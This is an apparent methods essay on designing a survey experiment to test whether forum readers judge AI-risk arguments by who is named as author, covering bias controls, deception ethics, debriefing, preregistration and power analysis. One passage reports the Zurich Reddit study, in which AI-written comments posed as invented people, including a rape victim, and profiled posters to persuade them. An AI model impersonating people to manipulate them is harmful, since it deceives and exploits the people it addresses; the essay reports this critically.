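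Forum readers might be more affected than most people, because attentive readers are the most likely to remember their earlier answers. In Jordan's experiments, the shrinkage was about 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and 2% among everyone else. The researchers warn that this difference could come from sorting people after the treatment.

The first estimate is safest in the questionnaire about familiar names, a week before the passages. Asking then would also make the question about catastrophe less likely to affect how people read, which is the priming problem that Blackwell and colleagues describe. Jordan's team found that putting more questions between the two answers didn't help, but both answers were always given in the same survey.

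Ratings of the passages have a related problem, since a reader's reaction to one name could affect how they rate the next passage. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers a simple version in which everyone sees two conditions in random order. If the first condition affects the second answer equally in both orders, the average difference between the conditions is still right. Otherwise, it is wrong by half the difference between the two effects. For example, suppose seeing the doomer's name first lowers the next rating by 4 points, while seeing the skeptic's name first doesn't change the next rating. If passages truly rate 5.5 points higher under the doomer's name than under the skeptic's, the experiment would estimate a gap of 7.5 points.

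Liu and Zhang show that the usual test for this problem often misses it, and they advise against using the test to decide whether to combine the answers. The first answers alone always make a valid experiment. Comparing answers about first passages with answers about later ones is therefore a useful check in the AI study, but the lack of a significant difference wouldn't prove that the earlier names had no influence.

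### Readers who guess the purpose

Participants sometimes work out what a researcher hopes to find and try to help, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. Telling them made no difference on average, even when the researchers offered money for the expected answers. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the effects are limited and that good design can normally deal with them.

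Forum readers could be an exception. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that people in online surveys don't respond to hints because they barely read them, but many forum readers would read every word. Mummolo and Peterson also argue that participants struggle to guess the hypothesis when they see only one version of the material. In the AI design, each reader sees all three kinds of credit, so the hypothesis may be easier to guess.

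Forum readers who correctly guessed the experiment's purpose might also mark a famous author down instead of trying to help, since many have spent years reading about bias. If they did this more than machine learning researchers did, the experiment would underestimate how much forum readers normally defer.

To estimate how much readers' answers depend on what they think the researcher expects, the researcher could deliberately signal an expectation and measure how far the answers move, as De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) propose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Here, the researcher could tell one small group that he or she expects famous names to raise ratings, and tell another that he or she expects them to lower ratings. If the source effect were 3 points in one group and 7 in the other, the effect without any hints would probably be between those values. The researcher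 would have to do this last, because anyone who knew the hypothesis could post it on the forum.

### Checking that readers saw the name

A source effect of zero means little if nobody noticed the credits. A question that tests whether readers noticed them is called a manipulation check, and asking it too early would reveal the experiment's purpose. In the fallacy experiment, participants rated all the comments and then chose from a list the label they had seen. Of the 505 participants, 415 chose correctly.

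Readers can notice a label without believing it. Gallegos and colleagues asked about belief, and 92% of people who saw a label said they believed it. They had also planned a second analysis that excluded the people who didn't, which removed 57 from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. In that analysis, the gap in persuasion between the two labels grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. Some of that growth may have come from the exclusions making the groups less alike, which can also happen when a researcher drops readers who recognize a passage.

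In the AI experiment, the check should come after all the ratings, as part of a short memory test. Readers could say whether a passage had a title, a date, an author's name or a note about editing, and those who remembered a name could pick it from a list. The questions about recognition and suspicious credits would follow, because they reveal more about the experiment's purpose. Everyone would stay in the main analysis, whatever they answered.

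### Wording and the main measure

For the chimpanzee passage, the questions might look like this.

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A week before, and after the first passage | What is the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future? | A percentage, with decimals allowed |
| After each passage | Suppose the factual claims in this passage are true. How strongly do its reasons support the conclusion that building such machines would put people's control over their future at risk? | 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely strongly) |
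| After each passage | Whatever you think of the passage, how likely is it that this conclusion is true? | 0% to 100% |
| After the extra passage | Does any sentence contain a mistake in reasoning? If so, which is the first? | A sentence, or "no mistake" |
| At the end | Which of these appeared above the passage about chimpanzees? | Title, date, author's name, note about editing, none, don't remember |

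The first question avoids the phrase "substantially disempowered", which one LessWrong commenter said they couldn't interpret. It allows decimals because many machine learning researchers will give small numbers, and the analysis compares odds, which are about ten times higher at 1% than at 0.1%. Log odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so the software should ask anyone who types 0 or 100 for the closest number they would accept instead.

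The main measure should be how strongly the reasons support the conclusion. Readers answer on the assumption that the facts are right, which removes one good reason to care who wrote the passage. The question also states the conclusion, so readers don't have to guess what the argument is meant to support. Two readers can give the same answer even if one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 40%. Because everyone rates six passages, the study would collect 4,800 of these ratings, compared with 800 answers about the planted mistake.

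The main weakness of asking readers to rate the reasons and the conclusion separately is that they may rate the conclusion both times. The researcher can check for this in the pilot, where readers see no author's name, by including a passage that gives plainly irrelevant reasons for a conclusion most forum readers accept. If pilot readers say those reasons strongly support the conclusion, the question about reasons needs rewriting before the main study begins.

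## Is it acceptable to deceive a small community?

In the example design, each of the 800 participants sees four passages credited to people who didn't write them, for a total of 3,200 false attributions. In half of these, the passage argues against the named person's known view.

### The usual conditions

Psychologists generally allow deception within limits. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) permits it only if a study has significant value and no honest method would work. Researchers must also explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Javdani and Chang list similar conditions that ethics boards typically set, and add that the risk to participants must be minimal.

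Experimental economists are stricter, and many oppose deception altogether. Their main objection is practical. Deception helps the team that uses it but can make research harder for later teams. People who have been deceived, or have heard about it, may refuse to join later studies, or may join and spend the time guessing what the researcher is hiding.

In their defense, Javdani and Chang point out that economists already accept experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious résumés to test for discrimination. They argue that false attributions may do less damage, since fake applications can crowd out real ones. They also cite studies in which deceived participants felt no resentment, and some in which they enjoyed the experience more than other participants did. But a 2008 review they quote concluded that the evidence couldn't settle the matter.

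The comparison with résumés leaves out the important fact that Yanis Varoufakis, unlike the applicants on fake résumés, is a real person, and participants read words under his name that he hadn't written.

Javdani and Chang also suggest that economists would benefit from discovering their own biases. But no participant in their experiment saw the same statement under two names, so none could tell from their own answers how a name had affected them. They could learn only the average for the profession, which they could also get by reading the paper.

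### What a small community adds

The economists came from 19 countries, and most of them will probably never hear from the same researchers again. The AI experiment needs 520 forum readers, including the pilot. If a fifth of them felt cheated and stopped answering surveys, that would be 104 people, in a community where 279 took the 2024 LessWrong census. The economists' objection is therefore much stronger here, and the harm would fall mainly on the volunteers and research groups who survey the same readers.

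Forum readers discuss surveys while taking them, so many could learn about the false attributions within hours, from an angry participant rather than from the researcher. Some readers also know the named authors personally or argue with them online, so a reader who believed that LeCun had conceded a point might congratulate him in public.

Participants may also be easy to identify. In the 2024 census, about 15% of respondents worked in AI, 10% were newcomers, and 27% had written a front-page post. If those traits were unrelated, the number of people with all three in a sample of 400 would be

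400 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.27 ≈ 1.6

A published spreadsheet could therefore reveal what a particular newcomer thinks of Yudkowsky's arguments. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem with their peer reviewers in *Nobel and novice*, so they replaced exact citation counts with ranges that each covered at least 20 people, and deleted anything in the reviews that could identify the writer. The AI experiment should group reading habits and professions in the same way. It should also keep written comments private, because language models can often identify the author of a short text.

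### The people whose names are borrowed

Unlike the participants, the authors credited with the passages haven't agreed to be part of the study, which makes them bystanders. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, a 2025 paper on deception in security research, argues that no amount of deception is justified if it significantly harms bystanders.

With two names on each side, 400 readers would see an argument for high risk credited to LeCun. Many of them work in his field, and they would believe for days that he had conceded something he rejects. A matched credit can also do harm, because the example design deliberately includes some weak arguments, and readers might think Yudkowsky had argued badly for his own position.

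If a correction came only on the last page of the survey, some readers would never see it. About 14% of the economists who got past the background questions quit before the end. At that rate, about 935 people would have to start the AI experiment for 800 to finish it. The other 135 or so would leave early, most of them probably after seeing at least one false attribution.

Screenshots of the passages could last even longer than these mistaken beliefs. A line above each passage saying "Edited for a research study. Not for quotation." would help, and it would be easy to add because the design already includes a note about editing. Inventing an author would avoid harming a real person, but readers would have no reason to defer to someone they have never heard of.

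### An experiment on LessWrong

Three earlier experiments deceived online communities, with very different results. The mildest took place on LessWrong in 2012. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern describes registering a second account to test whether an early comment could affect a post's karma. Whenever a participating author published something, a coin flip decided whether Gwern would use the account to announce an upvote or a downvote, with a stock reason such as "not enough math". Gwern didn't cast these votes. Gwern also used the account to write genuine comments elsewhere, so that nobody would notice the pattern.

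The experiment covered 17 posts. Those with a favorable comment averaged 44 karma and those with an unfavorable one averaged 21. However, one very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and the result was inconclusive. Gwern had planned to continue for a year but lost interest after about seven months, partly because writing enough real comments to disguise the account was a chore.

The post authors had volunteered, but the people who read and voted on the posts didn't know about the experiment. Gwern argued that nobody was harmed because the expected effect on an author's karma was zero, and that many other things already influence readers. He acknowledged that the expected effect is zero only if praise and criticism have equal and opposite effects. The 2013 experiment on a social news site suggests that they don't, since users there corrected unfair downvotes but added to unfair upvotes.

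Hardly anyone objected on ethical grounds when the results appeared. Most replies were about the statistics, though one person asked whether Gwern had criticized others for using second accounts. This is only weak evidence that forum readers would tolerate false credits, because the comments were trivial, a well-known member of the community ran the experiment, and the second account didn't impersonate anyone real.

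### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write comments on 1,061 of these posts. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, one version of the system first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing.

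The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterward. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

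Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee reviewed the plan, called the study "exceptionally challenging", and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team didn't follow it.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit removed the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologized, decided not to publish, and gave up the data. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies began.

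The deception also made the results harder to interpret. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the AI was allowed to invent a life story. Its apparent advantage over human commenters might therefore show only that people argue more persuasively when they can make up personal experiences.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and prohibit impersonation in places where people debate. The AI experiment is a survey, so such a rule might not cover it. But the experiment would be worse in one respect, because the Zurich accounts pretended to be invented people rather than real ones.

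### The flawed Linux patches

Developers of the Linux operating system review changes, called patches, that outsiders send them. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them three deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. Linux's technical advisory board reported that the researchers used false identities to send the patches (discussed in Cook, 2021).

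In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers wrote that they hadn't asked the maintainers first because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for bad patches. They also said that none of their three bad patches had entered the Linux code. That was true, but the experiment had seriously damaged trust. When the group sent more patches for another project in April 2021, developers suspected bad faith and began rechecking the group's earlier work, including 190 patches that had nothing to do with the experiment.

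A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers the board thanked for helping with the review. Others disagreed about how serious the original offense was. One thought it absurd to treat a bad patch like a medical experiment. A researcher who had helped raise the alarm replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and that universities must meet a higher standard than private companies.

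Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper from a leading security conference so that they wouldn't benefit from the study or set an example for others. They had come to think that researchers should ask community leaders to approve a study's goals and methods in advance. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* require researchers to disclose an experiment fully to every developer involved and get each one's explicit agreement. Forum readers who adopted that rule would have to reject all false credits. The guidelines also discourage ordinary surveys, because surveys take up developers' time and give little back.

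### Does asking for consent solve the problem?

People in the AI experiment would know that they were in a study and could leave, unlike those in the Zurich and Minnesota experiments. This answers the most common complaint about both of those experiments, but it also means that the usual excuse for leaving people uninformed doesn't apply. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), for example, reports an experiment that inflated the popularity figures of little-known software projects. It argues that the harm was small and that asking users for consent would have destroyed the realism. People taking a survey already know they are being studied, so asking for their consent would reduce realism much less.

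People who agree to take a survey haven't agreed to be lied to. One option is to warn them without saying what the lie is. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. The AI still persuaded participants, so a general warning doesn't necessarily make people ignore what they read.

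It could still weaken the effect of a name. In the earlier example, a skeptic's argument for high risk raised a reader's estimate from 20% to 67% if the reader trusted the credit completely, and to 50% if they thought one credit in twenty was wrong. If a warning made them think that half the credits were wrong, the estimate would be

(0.20 × 0.44) / (0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80 × 0.205) ≈ 35%

which is barely above the 33% for an anonymous passage. The warning should therefore be general, such as "Some information in this study may be incomplete or inaccurate, and we will correct it afterward."

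Giving the warning well before the passages would also help. A forum could invite readers to join a research panel and ask them to accept that some of its studies might conceal or misstate information. A reader who joined in March would probably be less suspicious in September than one who had just seen the warning. But people who join panels may be more trusting than other readers.

### Designs with only true credits

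In the simplest honest design, readers see real passages by each author. Half see the author's name, and the rest see "Name withheld for this study." In the invented results for forum readers, Yudkowsky's name raised the high-risk passage's rating from 55 to 62, and LeCun's raised the opposing passage's rating from 45 to 47. Both comparisons name only a passage's real author, so a researcher could make them without lying to anyone.

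This design could also test whether names matter more to forum readers than to machine learning researchers. If a researcher only wants to know that, the example design fails the psychologists' test, because an honest alternative exists. The researcher would have to justify false credits by what they add, which is the ability to present the same words under both a doomer's name and a skeptic's, including arguments that the named person would normally reject.

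The main drawback of using real passages is that readers may recognize them. The researcher could reduce this risk by asking the authors to write something new, though famous authors may not have time. The new passages would still be in each author's style, which would make them more realistic but also easier to recognize.

Huber and colleagues avoided false names by listing one of their paper's two real authors as the corresponding author, who handles messages about the paper. Some journals routinely show reviewers only that name. Reviewers knew they were in a study but not what it was testing, and 81% of those who had accepted the invitation agreed to continue.

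The closest equivalent for AI risk may be an open letter. Bengio and Marcus both signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so "Signed by Yoshua Bengio" and "Signed by Gary Marcus" would both be true. But many forum readers would recognize the letter, and it argues for only one side. Two opponents could write something new together, though they would probably agree only on cautious claims that few readers would associate with either camp.

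A researcher could also paraphrase an argument that two people have made, then label one copy "Yann LeCun has made this argument" and the other "Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this argument." Each attribution would need a supporting published quotation. With 12 passages and two names for each, the 20% error rate that Nathan Young estimated for AI Impacts' list would produce about five accidental false attributions.

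Using arguments that both people have made would also prevent the researcher from measuring the effect of a name fitting an argument, an effect of 9 points in the invented results, because such an argument isn't an admission for either person. The researcher could still compare the names overall, but only on subjects where the two sides already agree.

The experimenters could also say openly that the credits are hypothetical, as in "Imagine that Yann LeCun wrote this passage." This would mislead nobody, and they could pair any passage with any name. But readers would then report how they think they should respond to a name. Since most economists said that only substance should count, many people would probably give the same rating whatever name they were told to imagine. Finding no effect would therefore reveal little about how names affect them in ordinary reading.

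### Asking the named people

The researcher could instead ask each author for permission to falsely credit passages to them for a week. The authors would see every passage that might carry their name, the correction readers would receive, and the date. Readers would still see false credits, but this would deal with most of the harm to the authors.

Some authors would refuse. If each of four authors had an even chance of agreeing, all four would agree only about 6% of the time, so the researcher should start with a longer list. Those who agreed might be less combative than those who refused, and readers might react to them less strongly. Authors might also ask for changes to a passage, which the researcher should make under every credit so that the texts stay identical.

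An author could endorse a passage as a fair statement of the argument, even if they reject its conclusion. The credit could then truthfully say "Approved by Yann LeCun as a fair statement of this argument." Readers would learn that he hadn't changed his mind, so the experiment could no longer measure the effect of a surprising admission. It could still measure whether readers trust his judgment of what counts as a good argument.

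False credits seem acceptable if the named people agree, participants have received a general warning, and the researcher corrects every false credit afterwards. Some people will still object, since LeCun's permission doesn't give anyone the right to mislead his readers. If the named people refuse, the researcher should use true credits and give up the mismatched comparisons. The experiment would be less informative, but learning how forum readers react to a concession LeCun never made doesn't justify overriding his refusal.

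### Correcting every false credit

A sentence saying that "some names were changed" wouldn't be enough, because readers would have to guess which ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the debriefing told participants whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them, and gave the correct answers to the quiz questions they had discussed. The AI experiment should be equally specific. A reader who had seen the first version of the survey might receive this table:

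| Passage | Name you saw | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Competing goals, for high risk | Eliezer Yudkowsky | He didn't write it, although he does think the risk is high |
| A second species, for high risk | Yann LeCun | He didn't write it, and he considers fears of extinction wrong |
| Speed, against high risk | Yoshua Bengio | He didn't write it, and he is worried about catastrophe |
| Black boxes, against high risk | Gary Marcus | He didn't write it, and he thinks AI poses many real risks |
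| Handing over decisions, for high risk | Withheld | Written for the study |
| Large impacts, against high risk | Withheld | Written for the study |

Each correction would link to something the person had written on the subject. The message would also explain why the researcher used false names, say which people had given permission, and reveal any planted mistake in the extra passage. A short question at the end could check whether the reader knew what each author really thought.

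Deciding when to tell participants about the deception is harder. The conspiracy study corrected participants before they left, which is safest for them, but on a forum the first person to finish could then tell everyone else. Huber and colleagues avoided this by sending all their reviewers the explanation at the same time. If the AI survey stays open for seven days, participants would wait at most about a week, which the psychologists' code allows. Until then, the last page should repeat the general warning and ask readers not to quote the passages.

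The psychologists' 1982 rules, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, hold researchers responsible for ensuring that any delay in explaining a study does no harm. If someone publicly repeated a false attribution on the third day, the researcher should correct it immediately, even if that ended the study.

The explanation should go to everyone who opened a passage, including people who quit, which is possible because each invitation has its own link. On the same day, the forums should publish all 12 passages with a note on who really wrote them, so that anyone who finds an old screenshot can check it. Participants should then have two weeks to withdraw their answers. The researcher should report how many people withdrew from each version of the survey, because withdrawals that depend on the credits could bias the results.

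### Why the moderators should know first

The researcher needs the forums' administrators anyway, to send invitations to a random sample of accounts. The administrators can also judge better than a university committee what their readers would resent. The Zurich team had ethics approval. So did the researchers described in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, who retracted a paper about Reddit posts after it distressed the community they had studied.

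Moderators often want to help. One ChangeMyView moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy" to assist researchers, especially those who contact it beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The Minnesota researchers worried that asking permission would alert the people they wanted to test, but a few administrators can approve a plan without telling anyone else. Those administrators would have to stay out of the study, and the researcher could keep the preregistration private until the study ended.

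Their approval can't replace consent from readers. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022), a paper about research on software developers, discusses whether a few people can represent a community or whether every member must agree. A survey researcher can do both by letting moderators reject the plan for the forum and letting each reader decline the invitation. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok's work on secrecy, suggested also asking the whole community whether it would accept a certain kind of deception, without saying when it might happen. Researchers could ask this in a forum post several months before the study, and a clear "no" would rule out the deception.

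The same paper discusses whether a community should also have to consent to publication. This experiment shouldn't require that consent, because the moderators have a stake in the result. LessWrong's staff, for example, might prefer not to publicize a finding that readers defer to the site's founder. Before collecting data, the researcher and the moderators should agree in writing that the moderators may stop the study while it is running and check the report for anything that identifies a reader, but may not block or rewrite the findings.

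## What should be fixed in advance, and how large must the study be?

A researcher could analyze this experiment in many ways. Three comparisons are easy to defend: the doomer's name against the skeptic's, the doomer's name against no name, and matched against mismatched credits. Each would work with ratings of the reasons, belief in the conclusion, or estimates of catastrophe, and each could include or leave out readers who recognized a passage. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible results for each group of readers. If names had no effect and the 18 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

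1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60%

The tests would share many of the same ratings, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Critics of the forums could report whichever test showed the largest effect. Defenders could report whichever showed the smallest, which would be easier because a test on a small part of the data will usually find no effect. Neither side would have to cheat, because once the results are in, the analysis that gives the expected answer tends to look like the sensible one.

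Preregistration removes most of this freedom. Before seeing any data, the researcher files a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, the sample size and the analysis. The researcher can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were added later.

Gwern's experiment with first comments on LessWrong shows how much the choice of test can matter. Gwern stopped months early and had set only a loose threshold for announcing a result, a p-value below about 0.10 or 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the comments had no effect.) A test based on ranks gave a p-value of 0.11 for the 17 posts, or 0.20 without the most popular one. A Poisson model, which assumes much less random variation than karma has, gave one far below one in a million. Gwern published all of these results, but someone who wanted a particular answer could have published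 just one.

Huber and colleagues preregistered their peer-review experiment. They predicted that, compared with no name, the laureate's name would help the paper and the novice's would hurt it, and they set a target of 100 reviews for each of five versions. They also chose a test for whether to combine versions that differed only in whether the invitation had named the author. One pair failed the test because reviewers who had accepted after seeing the novice's name were more lenient. The team therefore left 221 of its 534 reviews out of the main analysis.

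### Registered reports

A journal can still reject a preregistered study because the result is dull. In a registered report, the journal sends the plan to reviewers before any data exist. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees to publish the result whatever it is, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

This would be useful here because a finding that forum readers hardly react to names might not interest many editors, though it would please the forums' defenders. Reviewers could also point out a bad passage while there was still time to replace it. The journal could set quality checks that don't favor either side, such as requiring at least 75% of readers to remember whose name they saw. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on fallacies, 82% remembered the label.

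The main drawback is that review can take months, and by then a passage might be out of date or LeCun might have changed his mind. The plan should therefore include a rule for replacing passages. The journal would also need reviewers who are unlikely to be invited to the study, which rules out many people who know the subject well.

### What the plan should settle

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
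| Main measure | How strongly the reasons support the conclusion, from 0 to 100 |
| Main comparison | Doomer's name minus skeptic's name, averaged over all passages, among forum readers |
| Second comparison | That difference among forum readers minus the same difference among machine learning researchers, using people who know the same names |
| Exclusions | Duplicate entries and answers given after a leak, but nobody for recognizing a passage or doubting a credit |
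| Stopping rule | Close seven days after the invitations, and compare no credits before then |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points |
| Choice of passages | The full pool, the pilot results and the method of drawing from it |

The main comparison uses two named authors because readers may imagine all kinds of people when the name is withheld. For the last row, the researcher could fill in the form that *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes for disclosing how an experimenter chose the materials.

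The plan also needs a rule for readers who quit halfway. The statistical model can use whatever ratings they gave, but Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that this gives unbiased results only if the other ratings are missing at random, which they consider highly doubtful. If a reader quits after seeing an argument for high risk credited to LeCun, the remaining ratings aren't missing at random. The plan could be to keep every rating in the main analysis and report how many readers quit under each credit.

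The stopping rule matters because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. In a simple comparison of two averages, a researcher who tests after every 100 readers and stops as soon as the result is significant will find a nonexistent effect about 13% of the time by the 400th reader, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

The smallest effect that matters has no correct value. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations. A random reader who saw the doomer's name would then give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the skeptic's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if names made no difference. If strong passages beat middling ones by 10 points in the pilot, a 5-point effect would mean that changing the name moved ratings half as much as replacing a middling argument with a strong one.

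### A plan written by opponents

A critic and a defender of the forums should write the plan together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. A pair like Garfinkel and Ngo, who disagreed about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, could do it. Both would approve the passages, the names and the analysis, and a third person would settle any disagreements. Someone less well known should send the invitations, so that readers don't guess the study's subject from the organizers' names.

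The two would also have to agree on what each result would mean. They might start with a table like this one.

| Result | Whose claim it would count against |
|---|---|
| The effect among forum readers is clearly under 5 points | Critics who say that forum readers judge arguments by who makes them |
| Forum readers favor the doomer's name by clearly more than 5 points, and by more than machine learning researchers do | Defenders who say that forum readers judge arguments on their content |
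| Both groups favor the doomer's name by clearly more than 5 points, and by about the same amount | Defenders who say that content decides, and critics who say that the forums are unusual |
| Forum readers favor the skeptic's name | Critics who say that readers follow the doomers |
| The estimate is too uncertain to tell | Nobody's |

A defender might object to the second row, since it can be reasonable to trust a reliable author on steps that are hard to check. The critic and the defender should have this argument before the study, because the objection would look like an excuse if raised afterwards.

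They should also write down how likely they think each result is. Say the critic gives a 70% chance that forum readers will favor the doomer's name by more than 5 points, and the defender gives 20%. Someone who had found the two equally believable should favor the critic by 3.5 to 1 if it happens, and the defender by about 2.7 to 1 if it doesn't. If both had said 60%, the result could not help anyone choose between them, and they would need to find a question they disagreed about, such as whether readers will miss more planted mistakes under the doomer's name.

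A programmer could also replace the three credits with the letters A, B and C until both authors had approved the final analysis code. Neither author would then know whether a choice that changed the result was helping their own side.

### Keeping the registration private

Registrations are usually public, but participants who found a public registration for this study would learn that the names were false. A participant who pasted a passage into an AI system with web search might find the registration within seconds.

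Researchers can keep a registration private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework, which Huber and colleagues used. The researcher could make the registration public on the day participants learn the truth. Until then, the critic, the defender and the moderators who approved the study would each have a copy.

With private registration, someone could file two opposite plans and later reveal the one that fitted the results. Having an opponent as coauthor would make this hard. For extra protection, the researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the document. Nobody can work out the plan from the hash, but changing even a comma would change the hash. Once the plan is public, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches. The researcher should post the hash somewhere forum readers are unlikely to see it, because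 an announcement about a secret study would make them suspicious of the next survey they received.

### Why passages count as a sample

The 400 forum readers would provide 2,400 ratings, but all of them would be of the same 12 passages. If LeCun's name happened to look especially odd on a few of those passages, the average effect would be larger than it would be for most arguments about AI risk. Another researcher who wrote 12 different passages might get a different answer even from the same readers.

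Psychologists have long known about this problem. According to Simonsohn, a 1964 paper by Coleman was probably the first to argue that researchers should choose materials so that the results apply to materials they didn't use, and a 1973 paper by Clark was more influential. But *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found that researchers still seldom took the problem into account. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", a supposed tendency for groups to make riskier choices than individuals. Nearly all the research on it used one set of problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

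The solution is a model that treats readers and passages as samples from larger populations. For ratings under the two names, it would be

rating = reader's usual rating + passage's usual rating + credit × (average source effect + reader's difference + passage's difference) + leftover variation

Here "credit" is ½ for the doomer and −½ for the skeptic, so the average source effect is the difference between the two names. The reader's difference and the passage's difference are random effects, which let the effect of the names vary from reader to reader and from passage to passage. The model also needs a term for whether the passage argues for high risk. In the invented results for the chimpanzee passage and its partner, the doomer's advantage was 9 points larger on the high-risk side. Without that term, the model would treat this gap as random variation between passages.

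Judd and colleagues warn that researchers setting up such models often mistakenly treat each reader's passages as if nobody else had seen them. The software will still run, but the results won't account for what the passages have in common across readers. They also note that complicated models sometimes fail to produce an answer. The researcher should therefore specify in the plan which terms to drop first if that happens, and test the code on made-up ratings before registering the plan.

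### How small an effect could the study detect?

The standard error of the average source effect within one group is roughly

SE² = a²/N + b²/K + 2s²/(N × m)

There are N readers and K passages, and each reader sees m passages under each credit. The source effect has a standard deviation of a across readers and b across passages, and the leftover variation has a standard deviation of s. All three are in units of the ratings' overall standard deviation. The last term has a 2 because the researcher subtracts one average from another, and both contain random error.

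The example design has N = 400, K = 12 and m = 2. If a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and s = 0.9, then

SE² = 0.00023 + 0.00333 + 0.00203 ≈ 0.0056

and the standard error is about 0.075. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, because 1.96 standard errors are needed for significance and another 0.84 to get there 80% of the time. That gives 2.8 × 0.075 = 0.21 standard deviations, or a little over 5 points.

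About 60% of the total comes from the middle term, which doesn't contain N, so recruiting more readers wouldn't reduce it.

The figure of 2.8 is also slightly too low. It comes from the normal curve, which assumes that the researcher knows how much the effect varies between passages, but 12 passages give only a rough estimate of this variation. Judd and colleagues use the t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty and raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.23. The table compares some larger designs, and its last column gives the chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, the size found among economists.

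| Readers in the group | Passages | Smallest effect, normal curve | Smallest effect, t distribution | Chance of detecting 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 800 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Unlimited | 12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 93% |
| 400 | 24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 92% |
| 800 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 98% |

Doubling the number of passages helps about as much as recruiting an unlimited number of readers. Researchers often overlook this. Judd and colleagues cite a review of studies in which participants judged whether people were lying. The studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 people to judge.

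Each reader would still see only six passages, so using 24 would not lengthen the survey. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* considers designs like this, in which each participant sees part of a larger set. But the pilot has a pool of only 24, so the researcher would need perhaps 36 to be able to reject some. Each passage would also get about 33 ratings under each credit from forum readers instead of 67, which would make it harder to spot a passage with unusual results. Even so, writing more passages is probably a better use of effort than recruiting another 400 forum readers, which would cost $20,000 and may not be possible.

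For the same reason, it would do little harm if only 300 forum readers took part. With 12 passages, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.23 to 0.24, so the researcher would have little justification for keeping the survey open after the week ended.

### Where the assumptions come from

The three spreads are guesses. The most important is b, which can be guessed partly from the economists' results. Changing the name lowered agreement by about half a standard deviation for one statement and didn't lower it at all for 3 of the 15, so a b of 0.2 around an average effect of 0.22 seems plausible. If b were 0.1, the example design could detect an effect of 0.17. If b were 0.3, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.30, and the study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the economists' average.

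The leftover variation matters less. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 31 people rated how attractive 60 faces were. About 15% of the variation came from some people giving higher ratings, and 26% from some faces being more attractive than others. The other 59% came from individual tastes and random error, which would make s about 0.77. Using 0.77 instead of 0.9 would lower the first figure in the table only from 0.21 to 0.20.

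The true effect could also be smaller than 0.22, since the passages contain more reasoning for readers to judge than the economists' statements did. If 10% of readers recognized the passages and ignored the credits, an effect of 0.22 would shrink to 0.20, and the example design would have about a 70% chance of detecting it. The pilot can't measure a or b, because its readers see no names. A small trial with credits could measure them, but it would use up more forum readers.

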